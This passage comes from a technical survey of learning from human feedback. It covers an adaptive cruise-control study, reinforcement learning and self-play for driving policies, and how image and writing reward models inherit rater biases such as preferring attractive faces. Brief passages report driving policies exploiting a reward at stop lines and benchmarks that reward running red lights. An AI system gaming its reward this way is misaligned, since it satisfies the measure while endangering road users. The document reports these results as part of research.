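Here $d$ is a position during the correction, $d_{\text{end}}$ is where the correction ended and $d'$ is the new position. If the driver accelerated between the 400-metre and 460-metre marks, the correction now starts at 370 metres and still ends at 460. The system never moves the start back by more than three seconds' driving, and it stretches less near tight bends. After removing any sudden jump in speed, it averages the result with its own plan and smooths it:

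$$v_{\text{new}}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{system}}(d) + v_{\text{driver}}(d)}{2}$$

The system averages its own speed with the driver's to allow for drivers who overreact. If the system drives at 70 km/h and the driver pushes it to 80, it will drive at about 75 next time. If the driver keeps pushing it to 80, the following drives will be at about 77.5 and then 78.75. When the driver changes the set speed with the control lever instead, the system copies the new speed exactly.

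The researchers recruited the 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance, within one organisation. The participants drove a 4.5-kilometre country route in a simulator on a moving platform. After two practice drives, they drove three times with the standard version and three times with the adaptive one. They could make corrections in the first two drives of each set and only experienced the result in the third.

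Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Of the 43 participants, 34 rated the adaptive version higher, six rated it lower and three gave both the same score. Scores on the questions about speed alone rose more, from 3.06 to 4.14. The share of driving time under some form of correction fell from 54.68% to 22.97%.

Part of that fall comes from how the researchers counted. For the standard version, they counted all the time a driver's changed set speed was active, but for the adaptive version they counted only new changes, because the system remembered the old ones. Pedal corrections, which give a cleaner comparison, fell from 22.32% to 12.04% of driving time.

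The adaptive version always came second because it had to learn from corrections to the standard one. By then the participants knew the route and the simulator better, which could have made them more satisfied or less inclined to intervene. They had also heard that the systems would adapt to them in some way. A group that drove the standard version in both halves would have shown how much of the change came from practice. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that mixing the order would have made the one-hour sessions much longer.

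Some participants complained that the system had learned accidental inputs, which were irritating to undo. The averaging rule helps explain why. If a slip of the foot raises the learned speed from 70 to 75 km/h, braking back to 70 on the next drive lowers it only to about 72.5. A more common complaint was that the car did not explain its speed. It could display a set speed of 70 but drive faster or slower because of an old correction. For this reason, several people preferred the standard version overall, although they liked the adaptive version's speeds better. The researchers suggest classifying each input by the driver's reason for it and learning only from corrections that a driver makes consistently over several trips.

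### One policy for everyone or adjustment to each driver

A shared policy can learn from thousands of takeovers, and the developer can test each new version before sending it to every car. This works well for rare dangers, which one driver may meet only once, but less well for differences in driving style. If some drivers want to take a bend faster and others slower, a shared policy will settle on a speed in between, and both groups will keep correcting it. Ren and colleagues' scorer also gives a lower score to the path before a takeover even if the driver was just impatient, so enough impatient drivers could make the whole fleet less cautious.

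Personal adjustment has much less data to work with. The Porsche system needs only a few drives because it changes only the speed on a known route, but a few drives would be a poor basis for retraining a large network that also steers. A simple setting for "sporty" or "relaxed" might also miss what people want. Schwager and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which commuters consistently corrected the car in a few particular bends but left it alone in similar ones. People also make these corrections to the automated ride itself, whereas recordings of their own driving may not match the ride they want.

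The two approaches can work together, with a shared policy for safety and a personal layer for comfort, though none of these studies tests that combination. Deciding where each correction belongs is difficult. A swerve to avoid a cyclist should inform the shared policy, while one person's habit of slowing before a particular bend can stay in that person's car. If hundreds of drivers slow down there, the shared policy or its map is probably wrong. Speeding is harder to classify. The standard Porsche system never plans to exceed the limit, but the adaptive one can learn to do so from a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator. A manufacturer that offers personal adjustment therefore has to decide which preferences the car should not learn.

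## Training a driving system beyond what people demonstrated

A system that learns from recordings and takeovers can learn only what people did in the situations they encountered. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) points out that each recorded scene has one outcome, even when several manoeuvres would have been fine. Imitation learning treats that outcome as the right answer, even if the driver hesitated.

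Dangerous situations are also rare in recordings, and adding more recordings of the usual kind doesn't help much. In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) increased their training set from 12,000 scenes to 103,000, and the model kept improving in common situations but levelled off in rare ones. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a similar problem in world models, networks that predict how a scene will unfold. They fail in dangerous situations because their training data contains so few examples, which matters because developers use these models as simulators.

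Developers try to get past these limits with reinforcement learning. Some add it to imitation, and others leave out imitation altogether.

### Adding a reward for safety

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with a reward, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

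The first part is the total reward over a simulated drive, with later rewards counting for less. The second part increases with the probability the policy gives to what the human driver did, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both parts guide the policy in familiar situations, but the reward is the main guide when the recordings contain nothing to copy.

The reward covers only safety:

$$R = \min(d-1,\,0) + \max\big(\min(e-1,\,0),\,-2\big)$$

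Here $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $e$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative when the car is off the road. A car that is 0.4 metres from a parked van and well inside the road gets −0.6. The formula doesn't reward smooth steering or stopping at red lights, so the policy has to learn those from people.

A classifier trained on human labels picked out the scenes most likely to end in a collision or near miss. Every method in the table trained on the hardest 10%. A run failed if the car hit something or left the road within ten seconds.

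| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Over all scenes it was no better, and it covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more cautiously. In a further test, adding a small reward for progress made the car go much further with little loss of safety. When trained on reward alone, the car swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scene it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind.

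The other road users replayed their recorded movements, which may hide part of the gain. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined method, 15 happened because the car had left its recorded path and another road user, following the recording, ran into it. The better imitation method had 6 such failures in a sample of 40.

Lu and colleagues worked with simplified descriptions of each scene, whereas in *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that drives from camera images. They selected risky clips of dense traffic and rebuilt each one with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can quickly draw from any viewpoint. The policy first learned by imitation, then alternated between practising in these scenes and imitating recordings.

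The policy receives a penalty and the run ends if it hits a moving road user or a fixed object, strays too far from the human driver's path, or points too far away from that path's direction. In reconstructed scenes it had not seen, the trained policy had about a third of the collision rate of imitation methods. But two of the four penalties depend on the human's path, so a car would lose reward for taking a safer route far from it. The other traffic in these scenes also follows recordings.

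*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes DriveDPO (2025) as taking its feedback from written safety rules. The policy first learns from a combination of similarity to human driving and a rule-based safety score. It then learns from preference comparisons in which the rejected path resembles human driving but is unsafe. For example, a path might run only 30 centimetres from the human's and still clip a parked car. That path would score almost perfectly under imitation, but the comparison teaches the policy to avoid it. No human rater makes these comparisons, and the method needs no separate reward model.

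*World Engine* looks for danger in places where the policy already fails. Its developers, some of them at Huawei, had an imitation-trained policy drive through recorded scenes and flagged 5,340 that it handled badly. They rebuilt flagged scenes in 3D, and another network generated new movements for the surrounding traffic, such as a sharper cut-in. One recorded scene can produce hundreds of variations. The policy then practised in them to maximise

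$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) - \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for safety, comfort and progress over a drive $\tau$, and $o_t$ is what the cameras show at step $t$. KL measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model. This penalty, together with a share of ordinary recordings in the training data, keeps the policy from forgetting how to drive in normal traffic.

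The team estimated by extrapolation that this practice helped about as much on rare scenes in closed-loop simulation as 14 times more ordinary training data would have. They also applied the method to a Huawei production system trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. Its collision rate fell by up to 45.5% in a test of more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, and a car running the new policy drove about 200 kilometres on real roads without a human taking over. The drop in simulated collisions is substantial because the system was already strong, but the road test was far too short to measure how often the car would crash.

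### Learning in traffic made of copies

In self-play, simulated road users learn by driving among copies of themselves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without any recorded human driving. Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator loads one of eight synthetic maps, which have 136 kilometres of lanes between them, and stretches, skews or flips it.
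2. It places up to 150 road users at random. Each gets a destination, a type (such as car, lorry or bicycle) and its own reward weights. A driver with a low penalty for red lights is more likely to run them.
3. One small network chooses the next action for every road user. It knows the destination and weights of the one it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with strangers.
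4. Road users earn rewards for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes. They lose reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.
5. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward $V(s)$ from each situation. The program uses it to work out whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.
6. The program discards up to 80% of the steps, keeping those with the biggest surprises. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

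Over a single step, the surprise is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the program combines these values over later steps too. On a clear, straight road the critic predicts the outcome well and $\delta_t$ is close to zero. Self-play therefore produces a great deal of uneventful driving, just as a fleet of real cars does, but the program can throw it away and cheaply make more.

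A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000. The policy needed about 90 million kilometres to learn to merge reliably from several blocked lanes into one. Learning to merge three streams of traffic without traffic lights took the full run.

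The finished policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three public tests, including nuPlan, which uses recorded real drives. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed none of them on the policy. They attributed nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise. This is the developers' own judgement, although they published videos of the failures.

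In longer simulations, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. According to a figure the paper cites, human drivers in San Francisco crash as often as once every 24,800 kilometres. The comparison unfairly favours the policy, because the same policy also controlled every other road user in the simulation and was set to put safety first.

Another team used similar methods to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports worse results than GIGAFLOW's on public tests. The policies chose the correct lane for turns and got through junctions without collisions, but they also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. Self-play naturally produces this reliance, because when copies of a policy give way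 in training, the policy learns to expect other cars to do the same.

GIGAFLOW's policy receives the positions of other road users directly, so a real car would need another way to obtain those positions. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a similar self-play system that uses maps of real cities and scored higher than GIGAFLOW on nuPlan. In *TerraTransfer++* (2026), the TerraZero policy teaches a second policy that drives from camera images. Rowe and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that camera-based policies improved in proportion to the amount of self-play training.

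### DriveZero's teacher and student

DriveZero also trains a teacher with full information and then a student that has only cameras, but its teacher practises in scenes taken from driving logs. Training started from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes and ran up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Some surrounding cars replay the recording, others follow a simple rule that keeps a safe gap to the car ahead, and a few brake suddenly. In the version the paper tests most fully, only the teacher's car is learning.

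The teacher starts with random behaviour and never copies a human action. At each step $t$ its reward is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

$h_t$ is a penalty of 1 for a collision or around 2 for leaving the road. $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is a bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. The six $q$ values are grades from 0 to 1 for lane crossing, position in the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, five perfect grades and one of 0.2 give 0.2, whereas an average would give 0.87. Very smooth driving therefore can't make up for following too closely. A whole run lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect grades throughout earn 1 point, the same as the penalty for one collision.

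Each log entry pairs camera images with the exact positions of everything in the scene. The teacher uses the positions to drive a four-second path, and the student learns to produce that path from the images. The developers can also give the teacher a different destination and see how it would drive there, which they can't learn from a recording because the human driver went only one way.

In a controlled comparison on a test called NAVSIM, a student trained on human paths scored 93.92, and one trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.61. Adding the alternative destinations raised the score to 94.41. The teacher's paths were no better to learn from than the human ones, but the teacher could supply many more of them.

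### What a score of 93.57 counts

The teacher, not the camera-only student, averaged 93.57 over six nuPlan tests. At each step, it ran a short search that simulated up to 64 possible actions before choosing one. Each test scene lasts 15 seconds, and the score combines safety, progress, comfort, and rules such as keeping to the speed limit and driving in the right direction. For comparison, the benchmark replays the human driver's path.

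| Test set | Other cars | Replayed human | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Follow the recording | 93.53 | 95.54 |
| Standard | React | 80.32 | 94.53 |
| Hard | Follow the recording | 85.96 | 91.13 |
| Hard | React | 68.80 | 89.15 |
| Random | Follow the recording | 94.03 | 95.93 |
| Random | React | 75.86 | 95.12 |

The replay averages 83.1, which makes the teacher look 10.5 points better than people. Most of that gap comes from the tests in which other cars react. A simulated car may brake where the real one didn't. A human driver would have braked in response, but the replay hits the car because a recording can't respond. When the other cars follow the recording too, the average gap shrinks to 3 points. The teacher still scores higher under nuPlan's rules, but those rules take points off drives that people completed in real traffic, so they differ from ordinary ideas of good driving.

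They also ignore red lights. The teacher can detect the lights but receives no reward for stopping at them. When the developers added such a reward in a separate experiment, violations in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the nuPlan score dropped in all six tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had already noted that running a red light can raise a policy's nuPlan score, because the benchmark rewards progress and penalises hard braking.

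The student's results also need careful interpretation. It scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, level with the human driver, and a version trained on extra simulated scenes scored 95.3. That version beat the human only on progress, by 92.5 to 87.5. On avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, the human scored 100 and the student between 97.3 and 99.4. Xiaomi shows scenes in which the human hesitates although the road ahead is clear. Such hesitation sometimes wastes time, but a driver may also have seen a pedestrian glance at the kerb. The student is also trained to predict NAVSIM's score for each candidate path and pick the highest, while the human drivers weren't trying to get a high score.

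HUGSIM, a closed-loop test that uses reconstructed camera images, is harder. The student scored highest among the systems compared, but completed only 54.5% of the route on average.

Xiaomi has also put a version of the teacher in a small fleet, with onboard software to detect other road users. Xiaomi trained this version on its own logs, with copies of the policy driving some of the other cars. The policy has driven on a crowded city road, which shows that a policy trained without human demonstrations can work in real traffic. Xiaomi gives no failure rate, so the drive doesn't show that the policy is safer than a person.

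### The human input that remains

None of these systems learns without people. The table lists what each one still takes from them.

| System | Human driving to copy | Maps and scenes | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation Is Not Enough | Yes | Recorded scenes and traffic | Distance to vehicles and road edge |
| RAD | Yes | Rebuilt recordings | Collisions and departure from the human's path |
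| World Engine | Yes | Rebuilt recordings with new traffic | Safety, comfort and progress |
| GIGAFLOW | No | Synthetic maps | Goals, collisions, lanes, signals and comfort |
| DriveZero's teacher | No | Recorded scenes, traffic and goals | Collisions, goals and six driving grades |

DriveZero's training goals come from where the human driver later went, so people still choose the destinations even though the policy finds its own way there. Engineers also wrote the rule that the reactive traffic follows. Most importantly, people decide what counts in the reward and the test. An imitation learner can pick up stopping at red lights without anyone writing it down, but for a policy trained by reward, someone has to remember to include it.

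### Whether demonstrations are still needed

Judged only by simulated collisions, human demonstrations look less necessary as driving policies train on more maps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps without human driving had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9% among rule-driven cars. Adding half an hour of human driving cut the rate to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on more maps without human driving lowered it much further, to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000.

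However, collision rates leave out much of what drivers learn from one another, such as who goes first when two cars meet on a street narrowed by parked vehicles. In one city it may be the driver nearer the gap, and in another the driver going uphill. Self-play can settle on either rule, or on a third that no human uses, and any of them works when every driver is a copy of the same policy. On a real street, a car that follows the wrong rule either blocks the road or goes when the other driver expects it to wait. According to *SPACeR* (2025), policies trained only for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Its method rewards self-play policies for behavior to which a model trained on human driving assigns high probability.

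GIGAFLOW randomizes its reward weights, so the policy practises with cautious, aggressive and lawless drivers. This offers some protection, mainly by teaching the policy to cope when other drivers behave unexpectedly. It does less to stop the policy from driving in ways they don't expect.

Some local driving customs, such as creeping through stop signs, aren't worth keeping, and a well-written reward wouldn't encourage them. But developers who start from reward rather than demonstrations have to discover which useful habits the car lacks, and they may do so only after it has confused someone.

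For now, combining human demonstrations with further training has the better case for use on public roads. World Engine kept its imitation-trained policy as an anchor and still cut simulated collisions sharply in a production system, and a small amount of human driving can give self-play a similar anchor. Companies may therefore need much less human driving to copy. They will still need recordings from each new city, at least to check whether their cars behave as people there expect.

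## Collecting judgements of creative work and training a reward model

In creative work, a reward model trained on people's judgements replaces a hand-written reward. What it learns depends on the prompts, the raters and the instructions.

### From prompts to a tested model

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) began with a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed into an image generator. They used software to compare the prompts and pick 10,000 varied ones, so that popular subjects would not dominate. For each selected prompt, they took four to nine pictures from the same collection.

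They then wrote instructions for the raters. A good picture had to match the prompt, show things correctly (for example, Spider-Man should have two legs) and contain nothing harmful or distressing. These aims can conflict, so for most prompts the instructions put correctness and harmlessness ahead of matching the prompt. The Qwen-Image-2.0 team later told its raters to put matching the prompt first, so two reward models can differ even when their raters have the same taste.

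An annotation company supplied the raters, nearly all of them college-educated. Applicants studied the instructions and took a test, and the team rejected those whose answers differed too much from those of the researchers and the other raters. For each prompt, a rater scored every picture on three seven-point scales and ticked boxes for faults such as distorted bodies, which appeared in about a fifth of the pictures. The rater then ranked the pictures from best to worst. A ranking of nine pictures gives up to 36 pairs, so two months of work on 8,878 usable prompts produced 136,892 comparisons.

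The reward model takes in a prompt and a picture and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the picture the rater preferred gets the higher number. On 466 prompts held back for testing, the model agreed with the rater on 65.1% of pairs, about as often as two raters agreed with each other (65.3%). Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from raters who agreed more closely with the researchers, so the result doesn't show how well the model predicts the preferences of people with different tastes.

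### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two pictures for the same prompt. This is the earlier formula for human choices with $\beta = 1$, so a gap of 1 again gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so it is the same for scores of 3 and 2 as for 103 and 102.

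For each comparison, the training loss is $-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$. If A scores one point more than B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together.

Suppose that 100 raters compare a photographic picture of a lighthouse with a charcoal drawing of it, and 60 choose the photographic one. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 60%, which requires a gap of

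$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The gap would be the same if all 100 raters were almost undecided, or if 60 slightly preferred the photographic picture and 40 hated it. The score also doesn't show that a group of people reliably prefers charcoal.

A developer who uses the score to choose between the two pictures will pick the photographic one every time, not 60% of the time, so the other 40 raters never get the picture they wanted. Training a generator on such scores can also make its pictures less varied, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found with a widely used reward model.

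### Four collections of image preferences

*ImageReward* is one of four widely used collections of image preferences. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences through a free web app where people typed a prompt, saw two pictures and clicked the better one. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) contains contractors' rankings of pictures from nine generators and some real photographs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added newer generators, better photographs and choices made by users of the image service Midjourney.

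The instructions also differed, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares several of them. The later size for Pick-a-Pic comes from *FestDPO* (2026).

| Collection | Comparisons | What raters consider | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 at first, 851,293 in version 2 | Which picture they personally prefer (ties allowed) | App users judging pictures for their own prompts |
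| ImageReward | 136,892 | Match with the prompt, correctness, harmlessness | Trained contractors |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | Personal taste, match with the prompt, image quality | 57 contractors without art training, including 7 checkers |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Beauty, match with the prompt, coherence | 9 to 19 raters per pair, plus Midjourney users |

Pick-a-Pic's users know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, but an outside rater has to guess. Friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68.0% when predicting the users' choices, and PickScore, the reward model trained on those choices, scored 70.5%. Random guessing scored 56.8% because a tie earned half a point. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but they compared it only with people who had to guess what the users wanted.

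Open apps also collect uneven data. Wu and colleagues found that over a third of Pick-a-Pic's comparisons came from prompts that appeared more than 50 times. In their own source, 15% of prompts named the same fantasy illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts in plain sentences with fewer style words. This made the comparison fairer to generators that had never learned those names, but also removed some of what users had asked for.

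Raters agree much less when the pictures are close in quality. Ten people ranked each group of pictures in the HPSv2 test set. They agreed 93% of the time when one generator was far better than the other, but only about 62% of the time for some evenly matched pairs. As generators improve and obvious faults become rarer, raters' choices probably depend more on taste.

Much of this disagreement is missing from the training data. For HPSv2, only one person ranked each training group, so a choice that would have split 60–40 looks the same as a unanimous one. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on rated pairs with more than 95% agreement, which excludes 60–40 splits. In use, the model must still score pictures that would divide people this way, so it has to extrapolate from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed.

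HPSv3 predicts an average score for each picture and how uncertain that score is. This raised its accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%, but the uncertainty estimate doesn't show which people prefer which picture.

HPSv3's raters agreed with each other more than HPSv2's did (76.5% against 59.9%), which Ma and colleagues treat as a sign of reliability. The entry test may partly explain the difference. Applicants had to match the choices of a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs, a requirement that screens out careful people with unusual taste as well as careless people. Someone who shares the panel's taste on 80% of pairs passes about 63% of the time, while someone who shares it on 70% passes only 24% of the time.

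Predicting the choices of a different set of raters is harder. HPSv2's model matched 83% of choices in its own test set but only 64% in Pick-a-Pic's. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as in raters, so differences in taste don't explain the whole drop.

### Attractive faces and better pictures

Raters may also judge something other than what the developer asked about. Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". They then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

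The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws in AI-generated images could not explain the result. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image, under both the quality instruction ($p \approx 0.002$) and the aesthetic one ($p \approx 0.0006$). The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction ($p = 0.028$). Trustworthy-looking faces also tended to rank higher, but the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no clear difference.

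The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a public leaderboard based on users' votes. One team consisted of the less attractive real face from each set, and the other of the more attractive AI face. Leaderboards often use Elo ratings, which follow the Bradley–Terry formula with about 174 points for each unit of score. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the AI faces led by about 124 Elo points on average, enough to win 67% of direct comparisons.

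When the researchers matched the more attractive real faces against the less attractive AI ones, the real faces led by only about 12 points. The average difference in attractiveness was also smaller in this test, at 10 points compared with 34 in the first. The 124-point lead therefore shows what can happen in an extreme match-up and doesn't measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard.

Reward models show the same tendency. The researchers used software to change one of 40 features at a time, such as "chubby", "young" or "attractive", in 100 face photographs, and scored all 16,000 results. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference models, tying with "pointy nose" in one of them.

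| Reward model | Correlation of its score with attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Two scoring models trained without preference comparisons showed no such pattern. Several of the preference models started from one of these, CLIP, which suggests the bias came from the human comparisons. The editing software may have changed other things along with attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also rose with attractiveness in two sets of unaltered photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in each.

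The study's participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings. Flattering portraits may also be better lit, and the researchers did not directly measure the quality of each photograph. Still, the bias matters because developers use these scores to improve generators. One generator, prompted for an unattractive face, produced an attractive one when the researchers used HPSv2.1 to steer it.

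### What professional edits teach

Preference comparisons don't show what was wrong with the rejected version, so in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had professional writers edit AI-generated paragraphs instead. Each edit corrects specific parts of a paragraph and also provides a preference comparison, because the edited version should be better than the original.

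The researchers took published paragraphs, mostly fiction from *The New Yorker*, and used GPT-4o to turn each into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 then wrote 1,057 new paragraphs from these instructions. Eighteen trained writers made 8,035 edits and labelled each with one of seven faults. The faults came from an earlier trial in which eight writers described problems in their own words.

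Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20% and unnecessary explanation for 18%. Clichés accounted for 17%, even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid them. The other three faults were overwritten prose, lack of detail and inconsistent tense. The proportions were similar for all three models.

The writers often agreed on where a problem was, but less often on how to label it. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.23 when the labels also had to match. In one paragraph, all three objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two labelled it a cliché and the third labelled it unnecessary explanation. One simplified it, one wrote a new image and one deleted it. A reward model can learn from such edits that the phrase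 was weak, but the edits don't establish a single right replacement.

In a separate test, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of paragraphs they had not seen before. The version edited by a professional had an average rank of 1.5, the version edited by AI 2.0, and the unedited version 2.5. The AI versions did equally well whether a writer or the AI had located the faults, so finding a better phrase seems harder than locating the faults.

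Only 8% of the edits mainly added text, and most of the rewrites kept the original meaning. The collection therefore provides more evidence about polishing paragraphs than about coming up with good ideas for them.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained a reward model on an expanded set of these edits. The model learned from 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs and from the writers' quality scores, from 1 to 10. To test it, nine professional writers ranked three versions of each of 100 texts, which were a first draft, a randomly chosen AI edit and the edit that the model scored highest out of 20 candidates. The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

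When the reward model scored two versions within half a point of each other, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. The Bradley–Terry formula would give at least 95% for the larger gap, but this model's points come from a 10-point quality scale and don't mean the same thing as points in that formula. Developers have to check what a gap means for each reward model before relying on it.

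The reward model averaged 74% across five sets of writing comparisons, but one set inflates that figure. It pairs human writing with AI writing, and a program that only detects AI text scored 100% on it. Without that set, the reward model's average is about 68%.

### Professionals and ordinary readers

Professional judgement is expensive, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. Raw vote counts favour older stories, which have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was also the newer one. They also required a clear difference in votes, and removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often.

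A reward model trained on 43,827 of these pairs picked the more popular story in 78% of 2,480 test pairs. The best general-purpose AI model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% without this training. In a test with a smaller model, dropping the rules on timing and length gave about nine times as many training pairs but limited accuracy to 65%.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. Grammatical mistakes did not generally distinguish the losers. The professional editors put much of their effort into wording and sentence structure, but they were improving single paragraphs, which leave little room for a twist.

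The reward model trained on professional edits agreed with crowd raters only 51% of the time, which is about chance. This is weak evidence that professionals and crowd raters want different things, because no system in that test scored above 60% on the crowd's choices, and the crowd's judgements may be inconsistent.

The study of AI trained on individual authors' books compares professionals and general readers more directly, since both groups judged the same kinds of passages. They disagreed about the AI's prose before that training but both favoured it afterwards, so how much they disagree depends on the writing. Because the general readers barely agreed with one another, a reward model couldn't learn one shared taste from them.

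### Ways to reduce the bias

Changing the instruction is easy but may not do much. In the leaderboard simulation, the attractive AI faces led by 131 points when participants had ranked by aesthetic preference and by 117 when they had ranked by quality. Asking several specific questions first may help more. ImageReward's raters scored each picture for correctness and match to the prompt before ranking it, and its reward model's scores had the weakest association with attractiveness. But that model also differs from the others in design and training data, so only an experiment that varies just the questions could show whether they made the difference.

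The results also depend on who the raters are. In comparisons using AI passages generated before training on the authors' books, professional readers preferred the AI passage on quality 27% of the time and general readers 57%. If developers pooled equal numbers of votes from each group, the AI passage would win 42% of comparisons. That corresponds to a score gap of −0.32, which matches neither group's preferences. Developers can avoid this by recording who made each choice and checking for such splits before combining the votes. They can also detect careless raters by showing them the same pair twice. Unlike checking whether raters agree with each other, this doesn't penalise unusual taste.

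Separate scores keep more of this information. In the lighthouse example, both pictures could get full marks for matching the prompt and for correctness, while two style scores record that one group likes photographs and another likes charcoal. A generator could then offer both styles or follow the user's preference. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding back 50 of each person's comparisons for testing. However, these were the users with the most comparisons, and a new user has none. Scores for groups need less data from each person, but someone still has to decide which groups to recognise and how much weight to give each score.

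Developers can also adjust a finished score. Mannering and colleagues used

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $S$ is the original score, $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness, and the program chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to weaken the link between attractiveness and score while changing the scores as little as possible. For HPSv3 and pictures from one generator, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. This adjustment suits prompts that don't mention attractiveness, since a user who asks for an attractive face wants it to count. It also depends on a second model to judge attractiveness, which has biases of its own, and it can only remove a bias that someone has already noticed and found a way to measure.

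## Adjusting a generator to human preferences, and the loss of variety

A reward model can score pictures and paragraphs, but the generator stays the same until developers train it on those scores. How strongly they optimize for the scores determines both how much the outputs improve and how similar they become.

### Raising the reward without drifting too far

Preference training usually looks for the policy that maximises

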